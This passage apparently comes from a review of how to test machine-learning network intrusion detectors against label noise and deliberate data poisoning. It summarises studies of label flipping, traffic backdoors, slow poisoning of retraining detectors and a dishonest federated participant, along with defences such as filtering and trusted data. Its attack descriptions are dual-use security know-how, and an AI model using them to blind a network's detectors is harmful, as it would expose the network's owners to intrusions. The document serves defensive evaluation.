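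| Pattern of errors | Qing and colleagues tried both random errors and errors tied to a type of malware or an unfamiliar website |
| Baselines | Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues included correct labels, and noisy labels without correction |
| Cost of correction | Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues also applied their method to correct labels |
| Repetition | Qing and colleagues drew ten noisy training sets for each setting and used five test samples for each |
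| Alert threshold | Zaro set it for 1% false positives on separate benign flows, taken from the training pool and never from the test data |
| Share of attacks | Qing and colleagues repeated a test with fewer and fewer malicious flows |
| Another network | Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues took the new attacks from a different dataset |

Repeating the test at each noise rate matters because some wrong labels do much more harm than others. In the tests by Zhao, Birke and colleagues on failed computing jobs, one model's average accuracy over 100 runs was slightly lower with 30% noise than with 40%. With a single run at each rate, a remedy could easily appear to work only because it was tested on a less harmful set of errors.

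Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate is especially important here, because correcting labels often changes how many flows are labeled as attacks, which shifts the model's scores. Zaro's way of setting the threshold works only if the benign flows used for it are truly benign. The tester should therefore check those labels as carefully as the test labels, and add the artificial errors only to the training flows.

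## Testing the effect of deliberately poisoned training data

An attacker can choose which labels to change, so tampering can do serious damage with far fewer wrong labels than accidental errors would. The earlier example had 990,000 benign flows and 10,000 attack flows. If 500 of those attack flows come from one botnet, a faulty script that flips 1% of all labels at random changes 10,000 labels, but only about five of them belong to the botnet. If the botnet's owner relabels all 500 flows as benign, only 0.05% of the labels change, but the detector has no correctly labeled example of the botnet to learn from.

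### What the attacker has to reach

Poisoning experiments differ most in what they let the attacker touch:

| Type of poisoning | What changes | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Labels only | The labelling process, or a dataset that the victim will download |
| Injected traffic with correct labels | New flows join the training data | A machine whose traffic the detector's owner records for training |
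| Backdoor | The model learns to link a chosen pattern with benign traffic | Either of the above |
| Gradual corruption | The detector's picture of normal traffic shifts | A lasting presence on a network whose detector retrains on live traffic |
| Dishonest participant | One contribution to a shared model | Control of one member of a federated training scheme |

In federated training, several organisations each train on their own traffic and share the resulting models or updates, but not the traffic itself.

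*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) assumes an attacker who can change both flows and labels. Its examples are a poisoned dataset on a public hosting site, a fake copy of the original dataset's site, and an infiltrated or bribed annotation service. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers usually can't reach an existing training database but can often supply new data. For example, anyone can attack a honeypot, a decoy machine that collects attack samples.

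### Flipped labels

In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of tampering on three datasets of device traffic. Label flipping did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and a neural network were more vulnerable than a random forest and boosted trees. The paper doesn't give the share of labels changed, so an operator can't tell how much tampering would cause this damage.

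The ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere either. In a test on malware, *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that a random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong. The forest was less resistant than a support vector machine and a neural network.

Papers also use "label flipping" for quite different attackers. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) covers both random flipping and methods that choose which labels to flip. Random flips amount to label noise, even when a paper calls them poisoning.

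### Backdoors

An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing any labels. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who can add connections to the monitored traffic but can't alter or remove existing ones. The attacker also has a small sample of similar labelled traffic. The added connections are harmless, so labelling them benign is correct. But they contain a pattern that the model learns to treat as a sign of benign traffic, and the attacker later adds that pattern to malicious traffic.

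The main target was a botnet detector trained on CTU-13. Its features summarise each machine's connections over 30 seconds. Severi and colleagues measured the attack's success on 200 test points that a model trained on clean data had classified correctly.

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, gave the attacker limited control over the training data of a neural network. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and altered one or two feature values in a very small share of the flows. The table compares the two studies:

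| Study and detector | Training data altered | Attack success rate | Effect on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severi, boosted trees | 0.1% | up to 70% | F1 falls by less than 0.037 on average |
| | 1% | 95% | |
| Severi, neural network on features from an autoencoder | 1% | 7% | F1 changes by 0.003 |
| | 10% | 63% | F1 changes by 0.007 |
| Spelter, neural network, password guessing | 0.001% | 28% | No visible loss |
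| | 0.002% | 79% | |
| | 0.005% | 100% | |

The attacker in the first study could only add harmless traffic, whereas the attacker in the second edited the training records themselves, so the percentages don't show that one detector is a hundred times easier to poison than the other. The difference between the two detectors in Severi's study is more informative, because the dataset and the attacker's aim were the same. Features learned by an autoencoder made the attack much less effective at low poisoning rates, although the input format and the size of the pattern also changed.

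Spelter and colleagues emphasise that altering 0.001% of the data is enough. If they trained on 80% of the dataset, that is at most about 130 flows. But for password guessing, the published success rate at that level is only 28%, and reaching 100% requires altering 0.005% of the data. Some other patterns worked better when the least data was altered.

A high success rate can include ordinary evasion, since the pattern might also fool a clean, unpoisoned model. Spelter and colleagues found that clean models are often very sensitive to changes in a single feature. A tester should therefore add the same pattern to the same attacks and test them on a clean model. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the poisoning.

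Neither study shows that the attack would work on a live network. Severi and colleagues follow many of the rules of real traffic, but they warn that some of their generated connections might be impossible under TCP and that related connections can fall into different time windows. Spelter's patterns are edits to feature values, and converting them into packets raises the same problems as in evasion tests.

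### Detectors that retrain on live traffic

Regular retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to influence a detector. The classic study of this, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), examined a detector of unusual traffic volumes on an internet backbone. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how traffic on different links rises and falls together. It splits each new measurement y into a part that fits these patterns and a remainder r, and raises an alert if ‖r‖² exceeds a threshold.

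The attacker plans to send a denial-of-service flood across the backbone. While the detector is collecting training data, the attacker adds extra traffic along the same route so that large swings on that route will look normal. To do this, the attacker must control a router where traffic enters the backbone, or customers connected there.

| Attacker's knowledge | Average extra traffic | Share of later floods missed |
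|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 3.7% |
| Current traffic on one link | 10% | 28% |
| All links, including future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| All links, including future traffic | 30% | over 90% |

Rubinstein and colleagues consider full knowledge of the network unrealistic and include it only to find the limits of the attack. The attacker who sees one link is more relevant. A 28% chance of escaping detection may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

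In a slower version of the attack, the attacker added a little more traffic each week. With traffic on the route growing by 5% a week, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. Before retraining, the detector threw out anything it had flagged, but this removed only about 5% of the added traffic. Reaching the same miss rate within a single week took about 18% extra traffic, which is easier to notice.

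The one-week results use real traffic from Abilene, a US research network, with simulated floods. The slow attack ran on artificial traffic that stayed stable from week to week, because the real traffic varied too much for the detector to work consistently. A slow attack might be harder to spot on a network whose traffic varies that much, but the detector would also be less useful there.

Slow poisoning can take a lot of effort. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested autoencoders that keep learning from the sensor readings of industrial equipment. In its tests on artificial signals, the number of poisoned samples needed grew in proportion to the size of the attack they were meant to hide. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) mathematically analysed a detector that measures distance from an average of past traffic. It found that an attacker with unlimited control over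 the traffic can succeed, but the operator can strictly limit the attacker's gain by capping the attacker's share of the traffic or by stopping the detector from learning when false positives rise too high. Tests on real web traffic agreed with the calculated limits.

A newer kind of detector stores some old examples and mixes them into each update so that it can still detect earlier attacks. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tampered with these stored examples. Their detector learned the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 in four stages. Flipping stored labels lowered its accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%. A backdoor left overall accuracy above 97% but let 95% to 100% of the flows with the chosen pattern go undetected.

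The collapse occurred at a "1% budget", which seems to be the size of the store relative to the earlier data, so the result doesn't mean that changing 1% of the labels was enough. A version of the detector with no store scored 0.52%, which suggests that the flipped labels cancelled the benefit of storing examples. Any operator would notice such a collapse at once, so the backdoor is the more serious result, though both attacks require write access to the store.

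### One dishonest participant

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, simulated three organisations that each train a random forest of 100 trees on part of CIC-IDS2017. A server combines all 300 trees into one forest, which decides by majority vote. One participant flips some of its labels:

| Labels flipped by one participant | Accuracy of the combined forest | Accuracy of that participant's own forest |
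|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The combined forest barely changes because the 200 trees from honest participants outvote the other 100. Muallem and colleagues, who ran the experiment once, attribute this protection to voting and expect more damage where a server averages the participants' model weights.

The last figure in the table is surprisingly high. The paper describes flipping a random 60% of the participant's labels. With two classes, most flows of each kind would then have the wrong label, and a model that learned these labels should be wrong more often than right. The experiment may have flipped fewer labels than described, or flipped them differently.

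Voting could also fail for an attack that only one participant has seen, because the other two may outvote that participant even if it is honest and correct. In this experiment, 60% of each attack type went to one participant and the other 40% was shared, so every participant probably saw examples of most attack types. Detection rates for each type would have shown whether the dishonest participant reduced detection of the types it held most of.

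When participants share updates to a common model, the server can use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of unusual updates. It might take the median of each weight instead of the average. Another method, Krum, picks the update that lies closest to its neighbours. Both methods rely on most participants being honest and sending similar updates. But honest organisations with different networks may produce different updates, so the server may discard useful information about an attack that only one of them faces. Muallem and colleagues leave tests of the two methods on network traffic to future work. They also cite a 2020 study in which Fang and others designed poisoned updates that can get past both methods under certain conditions.

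Hallaji and others took a different approach in a 2023 study of label poisoning in federated learning. According to Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues, the method uses a generative network to create artificial label noise and trains the classifier on the noisy data, which its creators call vaccination. They tested it on the traffic datasets UNSW-NB15 and NIMS. Like adversarial training, it still needs to be tested against an adaptive attacker.

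### Why overall accuracy can hide the damage

In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a classifier learned to recognise vehicles by their sound. Changing 48 training labels, or 0.5%, made it mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples. For any model and any method of poisoning, if a class makes up a share β of the test data and the other predictions stay the same, misclassifying the whole class can lower accuracy by at most β.

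Attack types in network traffic can be much rarer than that. In another invented example, a test set has 100,000 flows, 100 of them from a botnet:

| Measure | Clean detector | Botnet's labels flipped | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Detection rate, botnet | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Detection rate, botnet traffic with the pattern | 95% | 0% | 0% |

Separate scores for each attack type reveal the flipped labels but not the backdoor, because ordinary test data contains no flows with the backdoor's pattern. Researchers can measure a backdoor because they planted it, but an operator who doesn't know the pattern has to look for it in other ways.

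### Records and filters

The most basic defence is to keep data provenance records, which show where each flow and label came from, who changed it and when. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that a downloaded dataset matches the publisher's copy. Good records also let an operator remove everything from a source that later turns out to be bad, then retrain. None of the experiments described here measures how much provenance helps. It can't reveal that a dataset was poisoned before publication, and real traffic that an attacker sent to poison the training data would still have a clean record.

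Filtering aims to find the poisoned samples. Severi and colleagues trained an isolation forest on clean data and used it to pick out the poisoned points when 1% of the training data was poisoned. Its F1 was between 0.012 and 0.019. If about 1% of the points it examined were poisoned, flagging every point would have given an F1 of 0.020. The poisoned traffic resembled ordinary traffic, so it was hard to detect by looking for unusual points. Correcting labels wouldn't help either, because the labels were already correct.

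A stricter filter can also remove harmless samples, and Severi and colleagues cite earlier work on malware in which cleaning the data could remove many of them. In network traffic, as with label correction, the filter could remove rare attacks. It could also remove traffic from an unusual legitimate application, which would then cause false alarms.

ANTIDOTE keeps suspicious data but reduces its influence. It replaces the variance that PCA relies on with a measure based on medians, which a few extreme values can't move far, and sets the alert threshold in a similar way. Rubinstein and colleagues report that it greatly reduced the effect of poisoning and hardly changed performance on clean traffic. This is good evidence that the method works for one kind of volume detector, but a median offers little protection once the attacker controls most of the relevant data.

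### Trusted data

In federated training, the server can score each participant's model on a small set of flows with carefully checked labels, kept where an attacker can't reach it. Muallem and colleagues estimate that this would expose their dishonest participant once it flipped 40% of its labels. When it flipped 20%, its model's accuracy was only 0.14 percentage points below normal. A participant that planted a backdoor might not stand out, because its model could do well on every flow in the set.

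An operator can also test each retrained detector on trusted data before it replaces the current one. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) studies the decision to replace detectors that adapt to changing traffic, but does not focus on poisoning. Comparing each new version only with the last one could miss slow corruption, since each change may be small. Keeping an old, trusted version for comparison would make the total change easier to see.

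To look for backdoors, Spelter and colleagues compared a suspect model with one trained on a small trusted subset of the data. They changed one feature at a time in both models' inputs and ranked the features by how differently the two models reacted. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked first by this method, but only 21st when they examined the suspect model alone. The method narrows the search but doesn't identify the poisoned feature with certainty. In one published ranking, an untouched feature comes first with a score of 0.914, ahead of the poisoned one with 0.889, although they report that the poisoned feature always stood out clearly.

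They then removed the neurons that reacted most to the suspected pattern and retrained the network briefly on clean data. For password guessing, the attack success rates were:

| Training data altered | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

The repair worked well in four of the five cases. Spelter and colleagues link the exception to the point where the backdoor first becomes fully effective, but with only one such case, this could be chance. They tested one type of model on one dataset, and the attacker didn't design the backdoor to survive the repair. The search also changes features one at a time, so it might miss a pattern spread thinly over many features.

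### How plausible the access is

The easiest kind of access for an attacker to get is the ability to send traffic that a detector's owner might record, and one infected machine inside a network is enough. But the attacker also needs the owner to train on that network's traffic, record it at the right time and label it as the attacker expects. An operator who buys a finished detector and never retrains it isn't exposed to this attack, although the vendor may be.

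Direct access to labels or stored examples is much harder to get, and Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues rated it unlikely in their model of realistic attackers. An attacker with this access would probably poison the data only to stay hidden for months or to reach many customers through one vendor's training data.

Poisoned public datasets mainly threaten people who train on downloaded data without checking it. Flood and Engelen's review suggests that many researchers do this. A commercial vendor with its own recordings would be a harder target. In federated training, the attacker must be a member or take over a member's machine, so the risk depends on who can join.

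Severi and colleagues note that companies repeatedly name poisoning as a critical threat in surveys about machine learning. These surveys measure concern, not how often poisoning happens. The studies described here all rely on experiments, and none documents a real case of someone poisoning a network intrusion detector in use. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such poisoning hasn't happened, because a working backdoor would look like an attack the detector missed. But without documented cases, nobody can estimate how common these attacks are.

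For most operators whose detectors retrain on live traffic, injected traffic and gradual corruption are the first attacks to test. Tests in which the attacker can change the labels matter more to vendors and to operators who buy labels or datasets.

### Evasion, label errors and poisoning on the same detector

Researchers usually study these three problems separately. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, for example, Zaro tested evasion, Qing and colleagues tested accidental label errors, and Spelter and colleagues tested backdoors. But they used different models, features and versions of the data, so their results can't be combined into a profile of one detector. Ariffin and colleagues tested forgetting, flipped labels and a backdoor on one system, but their poisoning tests don't cover evasion of an untampered model. They also report that no earlier work on such detectors had examined attacks on the stored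 examples.

Testing the remedies separately can miss ways they interfere with each other. A filter that discards unusual flows to stop poisoning may remove the varied examples that help a detector recognise altered attacks. Adversarial training adds artificial attacks to the training data, which may make a poisoned sample harder to pick out. Some remedies might help with more than one problem. Dropping the features that attackers can easily change, as elShehaby and Matrawy did to prevent evasion, would also leave fewer places for a backdoor's pattern. These are plausible guesses that an experiment could check.

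An experiment comparing evasion, label errors and poisoning needs one detector, one corrected dataset and one alert threshold, set for a fixed false-positive rate on trusted benign flows. The tester would measure detection of each attack type on clean data and under evasion, then retrain the detector with random label errors and again with the same number of errors chosen by an attacker. The difference between the last two results would show how much the attacker's choice adds to the damage. A further run with correctly labelled traffic injected into the training data would show whether cleaning the labels gives any protection against that kind of poisoning.

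The amount of poisoning an attack needs matters as much as whether it succeeds. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of injected samples an attacker would need to make a detector accept a real attack as normal. Operators can interpret that number more easily than a success rate with an arbitrary 1% of the training data poisoned, because they can compare it with how much traffic one machine could send before somebody noticed.
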